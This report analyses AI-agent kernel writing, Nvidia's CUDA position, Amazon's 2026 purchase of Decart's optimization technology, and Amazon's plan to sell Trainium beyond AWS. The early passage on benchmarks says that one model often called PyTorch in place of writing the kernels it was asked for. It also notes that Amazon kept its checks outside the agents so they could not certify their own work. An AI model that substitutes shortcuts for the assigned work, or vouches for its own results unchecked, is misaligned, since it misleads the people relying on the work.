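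Agents also sometimes call existing libraries instead of writing the kernels they were asked for. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written kernels for 30 operations from Alibaba's working AI services, giving more weight to operations that used more chip time. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests but used the required kernel language only 43.8% of the time. In many of the other cases, it called PyTorch. The best of six general coding agents reached 10.7% of the hardware's limit. But a specialized agent the team built, with a library of reference kernels and tuning advice, beat Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations in a smaller test.

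Amazon's team ran its checks outside the AI model, so an agent couldn't declare its own work correct. One early kernel was 5.7 times as fast as the baseline and passed the official tests, but its rounding errors grew too large on other input sizes. Fixing the errors reduced the speedup to 4.2 times. The agents then built on the corrected version and reached 15.2 times the baseline speed. The team describes its kernels as tested rather than proved correct, because existing proof tools can't model Blackwell's newest matrix instructions. The kernels also have a median length of about 7,000 lines, which is too long for people to review them as fast as agents write them.

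A correct kernel may still barely speed up a customer's model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' kernels in complete models against the code companies actually use. Kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation made whole models at most 1.25 times as fast. Part of the reason is that a kernel accounts for only some of a model's running time. If a kernel accounts for 20% of that time and becomes five times as fast, the model still needs 80% + 4% = 84% of the original time, a speedup of 1.19 times.

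Only a fifth of the winning kernel sets ran correctly in full models without changes. Some kernels failed when combined with others that the same agent had written. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller gain when they put their kernels into software that serves users, which already has well-tuned libraries.

### Whether the skill carries over to other chips

The most important question for Nvidia's competitors is how well agents work on chips that appear less often in the agents' training data. An early study, *MultiKernelBench* (2025), found that the best model solved only 8.4% of the tasks for Google's TPU on its first try, and that most models did much worse on the TPU than on CUDA. The study attributed this to the small amount of TPU code on the internet. *KForge* (2026), a system that writes kernels for four accelerators, also notes that most research on writing kernels with AI concerns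 Nvidia's chips, for which examples are abundant.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of this. In it, AI systems wrote the same 110 PyTorch operations in Triton for Nvidia and five other hardware platforms, including chips from the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX.

| System | Correct on Nvidia | Correct on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 92% | 83% to 96% |
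| AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 | 87% | 25% to 64% |

The stronger model got almost as many kernels right on other chips as on Nvidia's, and slightly more on two of them. But it needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and took 1.67 to 2 times as long. On one platform that the study doesn't name, its kernels also averaged only 18% of the speed of the standard versions, compared with 86% on Nvidia. Some failures were due to the platforms' software. For example, Moore Threads' tools repeatedly rejected code that mixed two sizes of whole number, a problem the chipmaker could fix without waiting for better AI models.

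Moving AI work to Trainium is harder than moving it to these chips because Trainium's best kernels are written in NKI rather than Triton. *NKI-Agent* (2026) trained a small open model on 647 examples of NKI programming and tested it on 150 tasks. When the trained model could compile and test its code, it solved 20.7% of them, barely more than the 20.0% that the same model solved with those tools before training. Much larger models probably do better. Amazon's NKI instructions for coding agents should also help, because they supply some of the knowledge that the training data lacks.

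AccelOpt is the best evidence that an agent can make up for a lack of examples by testing. Its designers gave it no tuning recipes for Trainium. They expected the method to work even better on GPUs, because models have seen more GPU code. On Nvidia's H100, it improved 24 Triton kernels by an average of 27%.

### What cheap kernels would do to CUDA and to Decart's software

Cheaper kernels would reduce one of the largest costs of switching chips. Suppose a company needs 100 custom kernels to move to another chip and would then save $1 million a year. If engineers charge $20,000 per kernel, the company spends $2 million and needs two years to recover it. If agents can write and test the kernels for $500 each, the company spends $50,000 and recovers it in less than three weeks.

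Nvidia can use agents too, but that wouldn't restore the old switching cost. If a rival chip does the same work for 30% less, and agents then make Nvidia's kernels 10% faster while the rival's stay the same, a customer would still save 23% by switching, and the switch itself would still be cheap. Nvidia would have to offer better or cheaper chips to keep that customer.

This argument works best for companies whose custom kernels are the main obstacle to leaving Nvidia. Agents help less if a company must also retest a large production system, retrain staff or wait for a cloud provider to have enough chips. The argument also depends on agents becoming about as good at writing kernels for other chips as for Nvidia's. In Zang and colleagues' test, they came close to that in correctness, but not in speed on every chip. And if agents produce the fastest kernels for Nvidia first, as Qu and colleagues'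 work suggests they might, its competitors would have to keep catching up.

Cheap kernels would also be a problem for Decart's software, since customers might not pay for DOS if a general coding agent could do similar tuning for a few hundred dollars. The evidence on how much specialists still add is mixed. In a 2026 contest to write kernels for the B200, a Baidu team entered some kernels that agents had written alone and others that agents had written with people suggesting directions. The kernels written with human suggestions were faster on every operation, according to Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*. But when Qu and colleagues required their agents to consult tuning guides, the final kernels were no faster. The Amazon team used a newer model and far more attempts, which may have made expert advice less important.

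Decart's work on model design is harder to replace with these tools. In the studies above, agents had to reproduce what an existing model does, while Decart also changed the models. Comparing a kernel's output with a PyTorch reference can't show whether a redesigned model's video looks as good as the old one's.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia has made its own chips easier to program. In December 2025, it added a tile-based way of writing kernels to CUDA, with a Python version called cuTile. As in Triton, programmers write instructions for whole blocks of numbers instead of individual threads. Nvidia intends its version to let the same kernel run well on future generations of its GPUs, which would spare customers some of the retuning that each new chip requires. At first it supported only the Blackwell generation. It doesn't produce code for other companies' chips, so it doesn't make it easier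 for customers to leave Nvidia.

Nvidia also uses AI agents to write kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark and an agent whose kernels reached a median score of 0.73. Nvidia later worked with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, on a system that attempted all 235 of the benchmark's problems using 27 B200s. Nvidia also gets work from other companies through the public leaderboards. Amazon's team plans to publish its kernels, so Nvidia's customers may get faster software from a competitor at no cost to Nvidia.

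In hardware, Nvidia has opened part of its system to competitors. NVLink is the fast connection that lets its GPUs exchange data as if they were parts of one large chip. In May 2025, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build this connection into their own processors. That December, AWS said it was designing its Trainium4 accelerator to support NVLink Fusion. Nvidia could then earn money from some systems that use Amazon's accelerator instead of Nvidia's GPUs. NVLink Fusion doesn't let Trainium run CUDA programs, though, so customers would still have to port their software.

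Besides its stake in Decart, Nvidia has invested in companies that use its chips. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the most important outside user of Trainium. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft, and Nvidia and Anthropic engineers agreed to work together to make Claude run well on Nvidia's hardware. The deal lets Nvidia compete for Anthropic's kernel work, which had helped Trainium so much. A few weeks later, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for fast inference, and hired its founder and other staff. The press reported that the deal was worth about $20 billion.

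Nvidia's executives describe CUDA's main advantage as compatibility. In November 2025, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that CUDA made Nvidia's chips useful for longer than other accelerators, and that A100 GPUs from six years earlier were still running at full capacity because Nvidia kept improving their software. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Jensen Huang or Not, NVIDIA Is Still the One to Beat*, Kress became interim chief executive a year later, when Jensen Huang resigned. Keeping CUDA relevant is still among Nvidia's next steps, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*.

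A long useful life matters to anyone who buys chips, since it spreads the price over more years. But the fastest code is not compatible across chip generations. About three quarters of the kernels that Amazon's agents wrote for the B200 contain matrix instructions that exist only on Blackwell, so they would have to be rewritten to run on an A100 or H100.

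## August to November 2026: how Decart was sold to Amazon, and how the press read it

Less than three months after investing in Decart, Nvidia was trying to buy it. Calcalist published the first public account of a sale, *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling*, on 10 August 2026. Nvidia and Decart were close to an agreement when another large company made an offer, which the founders decided to pursue instead. The price under discussion was $6 billion to $7 billion. Decart had raised money in May at a valuation of nearly $4 billion.

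Decart had found it easier to attract investors than customers. Calcalist estimated its revenue at several tens of millions of dollars and said its growth was uneven and came largely from projects for chipmakers.

Several of the newspaper's sources guessed that the new bidder was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI company earlier in the year. Musk had stayed in contact with Dean Leitersdorf since trying Oasis in 2024. Calcalist also named Amazon and the cloud company Nebius as possible buyers. Three days later, on 13 August, Doan, Gould and colleagues (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*, that the company in talks was Anthropic.

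### Anthropic's offer and its withdrawal

By 16 August, Anthropic and Decart were exchanging advanced drafts of an agreement, according to Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal after beating Nvidia*. The newspaper put the price at about $7 billion, $1 billion more than Bloomberg's figure, and expected Anthropic to pay mostly in its own shares. It mentioned Google and SpaceX as alternatives if the talks failed, but thought a deal was likely by early September.

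Calcalist's two articles give conflicting accounts of why the founders dropped Nvidia. The first reports that higher offers had emerged. The second reports that Nvidia's offer was probably the higher one, but that the founders and Sequoia Capital, Decart's largest investor, preferred that the company join Anthropic. *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition*, in Globes, another Israeli business newspaper, also reports that Nvidia offered more and that the shareholders chose Anthropic's shares.

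That choice made financial sense at the time. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Private investors had recently valued it at about $1 trillion, and some people in the market were discussing $2 trillion. If the shares had doubled in value, $7 billion worth would have become $14 billion. Calcalist's *Decart* page, which lists the newspaper's stories about the company, includes one from 23 August on this possible windfall.

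Anthropic was more interested in Decart's optimization software than in its video models. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) pointed out that the software worked on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and argued that this would help Anthropic win business customers who used several kinds of chips.

On 7 September, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had decided not to buy Decart. Anthropic had first reviewed Decart's business and technology, according to Calcalist's *Anthropic drops plans to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart*. The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* noted that both companies declined to comment to Bloomberg. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI*.

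The withdrawal casts some doubt on whether Decart's software is worth billions, because Anthropic's engineers had been writing kernels for Trainium for about two years and few buyers were better able to judge it. They may have found the software weaker than they had hoped, or decided that they could do the same work themselves. Anthropic's managers may also not have wanted a large acquisition just before going public. One of Bloomberg's sources said the two companies might still work together, and Globes suggested that Anthropic could become a customer, either of which would be odd if Anthropic had concluded that the software didn't work.

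### The agreement with Amazon

Amazon's talks with Decart lasted about two months, according to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), so they probably began within a few weeks of Anthropic's withdrawal. The talks were public knowledge by 12 October, when Berthiaume (2026) covered them for a retail trade magazine in *Amazon reportedly seeking $7B purchase of AI start-up Decart*.

Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) reported on 19 November that Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, was leading the talks for Amazon. Bshara had already worked with Decart and publicly praised the results, claiming that its Lucy 2 model reached more than 80% MFU on Trainium3. He presumably knew the software better than most buyers would, but he also had a stake in Trainium's success.

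The two sides signed on the night of Sunday, 22 November, and Amazon announced the agreement the next day.

| Bidder | Reported price | Reported payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Probably more than Anthropic's offer | Unknown | Decart ended the talks by August |
| Anthropic | About $6 billion or $7 billion | Mostly Anthropic shares | Anthropic withdrew in September |
| Amazon | About $7.5 billion | Amazon shares, perhaps with cash | Signed on 22 November, announced the next day |

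Amazon is buying the technology behind DOS and hiring Decart's three founders, along with their researchers and engineers. According to Dina, a person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Amazon is not buying Decart's AI models, which include Lucy and Oasis. Both run on DOS, so whoever continues to offer them will probably need Amazon's permission to use the software, as well as new engineers to maintain the models.

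The agreement depends on regulatory approval and other customary conditions, according to *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*, a summary of Amazon's statement by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. On 30 November, Peddie wrote that the deal was still waiting for clearance.

### Two accounts of the payment

Amazon did not give a price. The terms are known mainly from Bloomberg's source and from Israeli press reports, which differ from one another. Two Calcalist reporters, חזני and שולמן (2026), give Calcalist's version in *העסקה נחתמה*, which the news site ynet published shortly before Amazon's announcement.

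| | Globes | חזני and שולמן |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Form | Shares | Cash and shares |
| Timing | Depends on targets over five years | Several payments |
| Founders | $4.8 billion in total, if they stay for five years | No figure |

The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL*, which summarizes the Israeli reports, gives the price as "up to" $7.5 billion. That wording is safer if part of the payment depends on targets, because Amazon could end up paying less.

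Globes is also inconsistent about the form of payment. It describes a deal in shares, but estimates the founders' taxes as if Amazon were paying entirely in cash, then considers what would happen if they chose to take some of the payment in shares. The two newspapers' accounts would be consistent if Decart's investors received cash at closing and the founders received shares over five years, but neither reports this.

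The timing makes it hard to compare Amazon's price with Anthropic's. Suppose Amazon paid $7.5 billion in five equal installments of $1.5 billion, one at the end of each year, and that a dollar a year from now is worth 8% less than a dollar today in the usual sense of discounting:

1.5/1.08 + 1.5/1.08² + 1.5/1.08³ + 1.5/1.08⁴ + 1.5/1.08⁵ = about $6.0 billion.

That happens to match Bloomberg's figure for Anthropic's offer. The calculation would not apply to a fixed number of shares, whose value could rise in the meantime, and Decart's investors may not have to wait that long. Still, despite the higher headline price, Amazon may not value Decart's software much more than Anthropic did in August.

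By either measure, the price is high for a company of Decart's size. If its revenue was $50 million a year, Amazon agreed to pay 150 times that. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $11 billion for the satellite company Globalstar, about 44 times its annual revenue. Calcalist noted in August that Amazon had historically been reluctant to make very large acquisitions.

### Software or people?

The $4.8 billion going to Decart's three founders appears to be their share as owners. They own about 64% of the company, and 64% of the reported $7.5 billion price is $4.8 billion. They would have received the same proportion if Amazon had wanted only the code, so the figure does not show that Amazon is spending nearly two-thirds of its money on the founders themselves.

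The rest of the money divides in the same way:

| Group | Share of the company | Share of $7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three founders | 64% | $4.8 billion |
| About 100 employees | 6% | $450 million |
| Outside investors | 30% | $2.25 billion |

A longer Globes article, *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* (גלעד, 2026), also reports the $450 million for employees, which comes to about $4.5 million each on average. The outside investors, including Nvidia, had put in about $450 million in total and would get back five times that. If they share the money in proportion to their holdings, Amazon would pay Nvidia about $19 million for every $10 million that Nvidia invested in May.

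The payment terms are better evidence of what Amazon wants. Globes reports that the founders must stay for five years to receive the full amount, most of which is paid in the later years. It calls this period exceptionally long for an acquisition. A buyer who wanted only the finished software would have little reason to require the founders to stay that long. If half of the founders' money were paid in the last two years, each founder would give up about $800 million by leaving after three.

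Amazon therefore seems to think that DOS would lose much of its value without the people who wrote it. That makes sense, because someone has to keep updating DOS for new chips such as Trainium4, which is due in the second half of 2027. The condition may also mean that much of Decart's tuning is still done by its engineers rather than automatically. However, a long commitment also keeps the founders from starting a competing company or joining Nvidia, which Amazon might want even if the software worked perfectly without them.

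The cost of engineers' labor alone can't explain the price. The team of kernel engineers in the earlier Trainium example cost $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years, a thirtieth of what Amazon agreed to pay. Amazon could have offered all 100 of Decart's employees $5 million a year each for five years and spent only $2.5 billion. But hiring them would not have given Amazon Decart's existing code, and the founders, who owned most of a company that others wanted to buy, would have had little reason to accept.

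The terms suggest that Amazon bought both. Amazon can use the software immediately, and the five-year condition is meant to keep it useful. Nothing public shows how Amazon divided the price between them.

### What Amazon said

Amazon said Decart's technology would help it develop its own chips and improve inference for its customers, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, said, "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip." Amazon also said it had worked with Decart since 2025. Leitersdorf, Decart's chief executive, said joining Amazon would give his team the scale, customers and infrastructure to move faster than it could alone.

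Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026), a short report based on the statement, presents the deal as a way to make AI faster and cheaper for AWS customers and does not mention Nvidia. Dina's article mentions Nvidia when describing Trainium, but not when quoting Amazon. DeSantis's sentence would apply equally well to an Nvidia GPU, since DOS can speed up those chips too.

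### How Nvidia came into the story

Many reporters and analysts nevertheless treated the purchase as a move against Nvidia.

| Interpretation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Decart's technology will improve Amazon's chips and inference | Amazon |
| AWS customers will train models faster and run them more cheaply | Xinhua |
| Trainium will become easier to adopt | 24matins and 东方财富网 |
| Amazon wants to strengthen its position against Nvidia | 24matins |
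| The deal targets Nvidia's advantage with developers | Peddie |
| The deal will help Trainium move beyond AWS and challenge Nvidia | 东方财富网, citing other media |

The French news site 24matins' *Avec le rachat de Decart, Amazon veut donner un sérieux coup d'accélérateur* (2026) goes furthest in presenting an inference as Amazon's own intention. The Chinese site 东方财富网's *亚马逊据悉斥资约75亿美元收购Decart技术与团队* (2026) attributes the idea to other media reports within hours of the announcement, so its repetition across several outlets is weak evidence that it is right. In Amazon's home city, KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026) instead emphasizes better chip performance and lower training costs.

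The interpretation is still reasonable. According to Globes, Amazon is buying Decart's technology through Annapurna Labs and will use it to improve Trainium and Inferentia. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centers, where customers would have less help from Amazon in running the chips. Peddie considers ease of use important for that reason.

Some of the coverage combines two benefits that affect a customer's decision differently. Making Trainium easier to adopt reduces the work needed to switch to it, while making it faster increases how much the customer saves by switching. In the earlier example, a rival chip rents for 30% less but runs a customer's code at only 77% of its previous efficiency, so the customer saves 9%. If better software raised the efficiency to 95%, each unit of work would cost 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 74% of what it did on the old chip, and the customer would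 save 26%. Moving the code would take the same amount of work, but more customers would think it worth doing.

Faster Trainium chips could therefore hurt Nvidia even if DOS didn't make switching easier. That would happen only if DOS improved Trainium more than it improved Nvidia's GPUs, and if Amazon passed enough of the gain on to customers through lower prices. Amazon made no promise about either in its published statement.

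Amazon's own need to buy Nvidia's chips is separate from its customers' reliance on CUDA. Amazon could reduce its need for the chips by running more of its own models on Trainium, even if no customers left CUDA. Reducing its customers' reliance on CUDA is harder, because they decide what to run and have their own code to move.

### Other reasons Amazon may have had

Cheaper inference could justify much of the price even if the deal had no effect on Nvidia's position. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. If each costs $40,000 to buy and install, and DOS lets each do 10% more work, Amazon could do the same work with about 1.82 million GPUs and save roughly $7.3 billion, nearly the whole purchase price. It would actually save less, because customers rent many of these GPUs and run their own software on them. But the same improvement on Trainium would add to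 the savings, and Amazon controls the software for its own models and for many of the AI services it sells.

This explanation is the closest to what Amazon said. It also fits Amazon's decision to leave out the Lucy and Oasis models, which a company that mainly wanted a video business would have bought. And it fits Calcalist's account in August, which attributed buyers' interest to growing demand for inference and the rising cost of computing.

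Hiring is another plausible motive. People who can write fast kernels are scarce, and Decart's engineers already know Trainium well. Amazon made a similar purchase when it bought Annapurna for $375 million. Decart costs 20 times as much, but Amazon's managers may have learned from Annapurna that a small team can be worth far more than its revenue suggests. The five-year condition also supports this explanation.

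Finally, Amazon may have wanted to keep Decart away from competitors. Calcalist suggested in August that Anthropic had this motive, since buying Decart would keep a rival from getting technology that could make inference cheaper. Amazon had a stronger reason to worry about Nvidia. Decart was among the largest users of Amazon's AI chips and one of the best advertisements for them. If Nvidia had bought Decart, it could have moved the engineers to its own products and stopped work on the Trainium version of DOS. Google, which Calcalist named as another possible buyer, could have done the same for its TPUs.

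There is no public evidence that Amazon bought Decart for this reason, and the danger may have passed by late September. Nvidia's talks had ended in August, and Anthropic, a major Trainium customer in which Amazon holds a stake, would have been a fairly friendly owner. But Decart was still for sale, and Nvidia had already shown it was willing to pay more than Anthropic.

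## November 2026 to 2027: Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside its own cloud

Companies that want to use Trainium have to rent it from AWS. In June 2026, Amazon was negotiating to put the chips in other companies' data centers. In Paris, Peter DeSantis confirmed the talks but named no customers, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is in talks to sell its Trainium AI chips* (2026). He cited growing demand, especially in Europe, for AI computing under local control. A bank or government agency that won't put its data in an American company's cloud can use Trainium only if the chips run somewhere else.

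Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, confirmed the plan when the company reported its third-quarter results on 29 October. He said customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it "late in 2027." Amazon gave no price, customer names, exact date or specifications, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026).

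TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) summarizes further details that Bloomberg published on 29 November. Amazon will start by selling complete, ready-to-use systems. Engineers led by Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS did not build. Amazon has also rehired Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to plan the sales. Amazon may also sell its Graviton processors later.

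Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems before single chips because most large buyers want equipment that works immediately, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia*. Trainium's design is probably another reason. Up to 144 Trainium3 chips work together through Amazon's own switches, and a single chip in another company's server would lose that connection.

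It isn't clear whether the first buyers will get Trainium3 or Trainium4. TechSpot expected Trainium4 within months, but a few days later, at re:Invent, AWS said it would arrive in the second half of 2027. Outside deliveries could therefore begin around when Trainium4 arrives. By then Trainium3 will be two years old and have well-tested software, while Trainium4 will be much faster but need new tuning.

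### What changes when the customer owns the chips

Many AWS customers already use Trainium without knowing it. They send requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and Amazon chooses which chips to use. In late 2025, Trainium processed most of the tokens on Bedrock, according to Futurum Group's *Amazon Q3 FY 2025 Earnings* (2025). These customers don't write code for the chips, so they didn't have to move off CUDA to use Trainium.

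A company that rents Trainium directly has to adapt its own software, but AWS still looks after the machines. Amazon can also send engineers to help its largest customers. The owner of a Trainium system would have to do more:

| Task | Using a model on Bedrock | Renting Trainium | Owning Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model run well | Amazon or the model's developer | Customer, sometimes with Amazon's help | Owner |
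| Install low-level software updates | Amazon | Amazon and the customer | Owner |
| Find and replace faulty chips | Amazon | Amazon | Owner or a contractor |
| Connect systems to one another | Amazon | Amazon | Owner or a contractor |

Amazon could offer to do some of the work in the last column for a fee. But the buyers most interested in local control may also be the hardest to help. If a model slows down, the cause could be the customer's code, Amazon's compiler, a failing chip or the customer's network. At an AWS site, Amazon's engineers can inspect the machine and compare it with thousands of others. A government laboratory may not let them log in, so its own staff would need good error messages, documentation and measuring tools, and the software would have to work without frequent fixes from Amazon.

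Owners also depend on Amazon's support for much longer than renters do. A renter can switch to a newer chip when its contract ends, but a buyer loses part of its investment if Amazon stops improving the software. TorchNeuron already doesn't support the first Trainium, which reached customers only four years before the software's public release. Nvidia was still improving the software for its A100 GPUs after about six years, and buyers will probably want Amazon to promise similar support.

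Diamant said Anthropic and OpenAI would put a lot of engineering work into getting the last 5% of performance. Most outside buyers will probably start with TorchNeuron instead and accept some loss of speed.

Reactor, a startup that provides infrastructure for AI, began adapting a model to Trainium in March 2026. Its engineers had the model running within a couple of months, with help from AI agents and a few Amazon employees. Bryce Schmidtchen, a co-founder, was surprised by how quickly the software was improving and said the company now had a method it could reuse. The result is encouraging for Amazon because Reactor is far smaller than Anthropic. But Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware, and an outside buyer may not have Amazon's employees to help.

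An outside buyer could avoid some of this work by running a model that Amazon has already tuned. Amazon's Ergo has open weights, so companies can run it on their own machines. DeSantis told Bloomberg that Amazon had become interested in open models because they give customers more control over their data. A European bank could buy a Trainium system with Ergo installed and use it without writing any kernels. The bank would be a new customer for Amazon, but it wouldn't need to move any CUDA code.

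### How much a buyer could save

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip would sell for $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. The saving is smaller than the difference in price if the Nvidia chip does more work.

Suppose one GB200 does as much work as two Trainium3 chips when both run well-tuned software. A company could then buy 5,000 GB200s for $265 million or 10,000 Trainium3s, at $22,500 each, for $225 million. Choosing Trainium would save $40 million, or 15%. But if its Trainium software reached only 85% of the expected speed, the company would need about 11,800 Trainium3s to do the same work, and the saving would disappear.

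The calculation leaves out electricity, networking and engineers' salaries, but it still shows why optimization software such as Decart's is important to Amazon's plan. AWS can lower its rental prices from month to month to make up for slow software, but a customer who has already bought the chips gets less computing for the money until the software improves.

### How large the chip business is

Amazon has published several figures for its chip business, and they do not all count the same products.

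| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion a year | Early 2026 | Trainium and Graviton |
| Over $20 billion a year | April 2026 | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| About $50 billion a year | April 2026 | The whole chip business, if it were a separate company |
| Over $225 billion in commitments | April 2026 | Trainium |
| More than 20-fold growth in commitments | October 2026 | Trainium and Graviton |

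The first two figures are annualized. Amazon gave the first with its results for late 2025 and the second with its results for the first quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Companies usually calculate these figures by multiplying a recent quarter's revenue by four. AWS, for example, took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon calls a run rate of $184 billion. By the same method, $20 billion a year would mean about $5 billion in a quarter. The second figure also includes Nitro cards, so the increase from $10 billion to $20 billion doesn't mean that Trainium sales doubled in a few months. Amazon hasn't separated Trainium's revenue from the rest.

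The $50 billion is an estimate of the revenue Amazon's chip business would have if it sold its chips to everyone who uses them, including AWS. It is much higher than the actual revenue because it includes hypothetical sales from one part of Amazon to another, so it is a poor guide to how much Amazon could earn from outside customers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját AI-chipeket kezd árulni az Amazon* (2026) attributes the full $50 billion to Trainium, but MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives it for the whole chip business.

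TechSpot starts from the $50 billion estimate and suggests that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time the first chips ship, because executives say the business is more than doubling every year. If the actual $20 billion doubled each year, revenue would be $40 billion in April 2027 and $80 billion in April 2028, and between those figures when outside sales began. Even that growth would require Amazon to get enough chips.

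The commitments are contracts for future use and can run for many years. If customers used $225 billion of Trainium evenly over ten years, Amazon would take in $22.5 billion a year. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026) reports from the October earnings call that commitments for Trainium and Graviton grew 20-fold from a year earlier. A few very large contracts could account for nearly all of that growth, so it doesn't show that 20 times as many companies are using the chips.

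Jassy also said on the call that Trainium and Graviton had saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Much of that may come from Graviton, which customers can adopt without leaving CUDA.

### Who uses Trainium

Only a few very large customers used Trainium at scale in late 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Amazon's October earnings call. Amazon expected to reach more customers with Trainium3.

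The largest agreements since then have been with OpenAI, which committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity starting in 2027, and Anthropic, which secured up to five gigawatts of current and future chips. AI companies often measure capacity by the electricity it uses. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a total of seven gigawatts would power about 4.7 million chips.

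Curry (2026), in *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*, also names Uber as a user. Decart was already among the largest users, and several smaller companies have tried Amazon's new PyTorch software. But OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for most of the $225 billion in commitments, and both can afford to write their own kernels, so their contracts are weak evidence of whether an ordinary company could leave Nvidia.

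Even the largest users don't rely on Trainium alone. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Anthropic had difficulty running its models on Amazon's chips, has reserved at least $286 billion of capacity on Google's TPUs, and also uses chips from Nvidia and AMD. The site doesn't describe the difficulties, and Anthropic later agreed to use far more Trainium chips. It may use several suppliers simply because no single one could provide enough computing power.

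Use through Bedrock is less concentrated. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that the number of tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. Trainium's share of Bedrock use may have changed since late 2025, because Amazon has added many models. Still, most companies that use Trainium probably do so through Bedrock, which sales outside Amazon's cloud can't offer.

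### Chips, networks and cash

DeSantis told Bloomberg that the main challenge in selling Trainium would be getting enough chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and most other large designers, and its capacity is limited. Better software can get more work out of each chip, but it can't increase the supply.

Amazon's existing customers had reserved nearly all of its Trainium3 capacity by April 2026, and Shopifreaks described the chip as sold out by June. OpenAI's two gigawatts will start to come into use in 2027, when Amazon also plans its first outside deliveries. While supply is short, shipping chips to customers' data centers will leave AWS with fewer to rent out.

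DeSantis argued in June that demand for AI was strong enough that outside sales would not hurt AWS. Some outside buyers would never have rented from AWS anyway. On the October call, Jassy estimated that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

Outside sales could also reduce how much Amazon has to spend before it earns anything. To rent out a chip, Amazon first has to pay for the chip, the building and the power supply, then recovers the money over several years. A buyer with its own data center pays for the chip on delivery and provides the building and power itself. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. In the 12 months to September, it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Amazon has not given lower upfront spending as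 a reason for the plan, but it would make outside sales attractive even at a lower profit per chip.

Amazon has more control over assembling the systems. In September, it announced the expansion of a Texas factory run by Wiwynn, a maker of data-center hardware, with nearly 1,000 new jobs. According to Amazon (2026), the factory will make custom hardware for Amazon's data centers in the United States. The expansion could help Amazon build more servers, but it doesn't increase TSMC's chipmaking capacity.

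Networking is another possible obstacle. AWS connects its machines with equipment and software it designed itself, while other data centers use products from many companies. Amazon's engineers are checking whether Trainium works with those products. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell an integrated package.

A slower network can waste much of a chip's speed in training. Suppose the chips in a large system calculate for 0.8 seconds on each batch, then spend 0.2 seconds exchanging results. If the customer's network is half as fast as Amazon's, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds and each batch takes 1.2 seconds instead of 1.0, so the same training run takes 20% longer, even with perfect kernels. Good software can hide some of the delay by exchanging early results while the chips are still calculating, but engineers may have to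 retune it for each type of network. A service that runs small models can avoid most of the delay because each model fits on one system.

### Amazon's continuing purchases from Nvidia

Amazon will remain one of Nvidia's largest customers while competing with it. Haranas quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying at re:Invent that AWS had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and saw demand for them from almost every type of customer. AWS's plan to install 2 million more GPUs over two years suggests that it doesn't expect most customers to leave CUDA soon.

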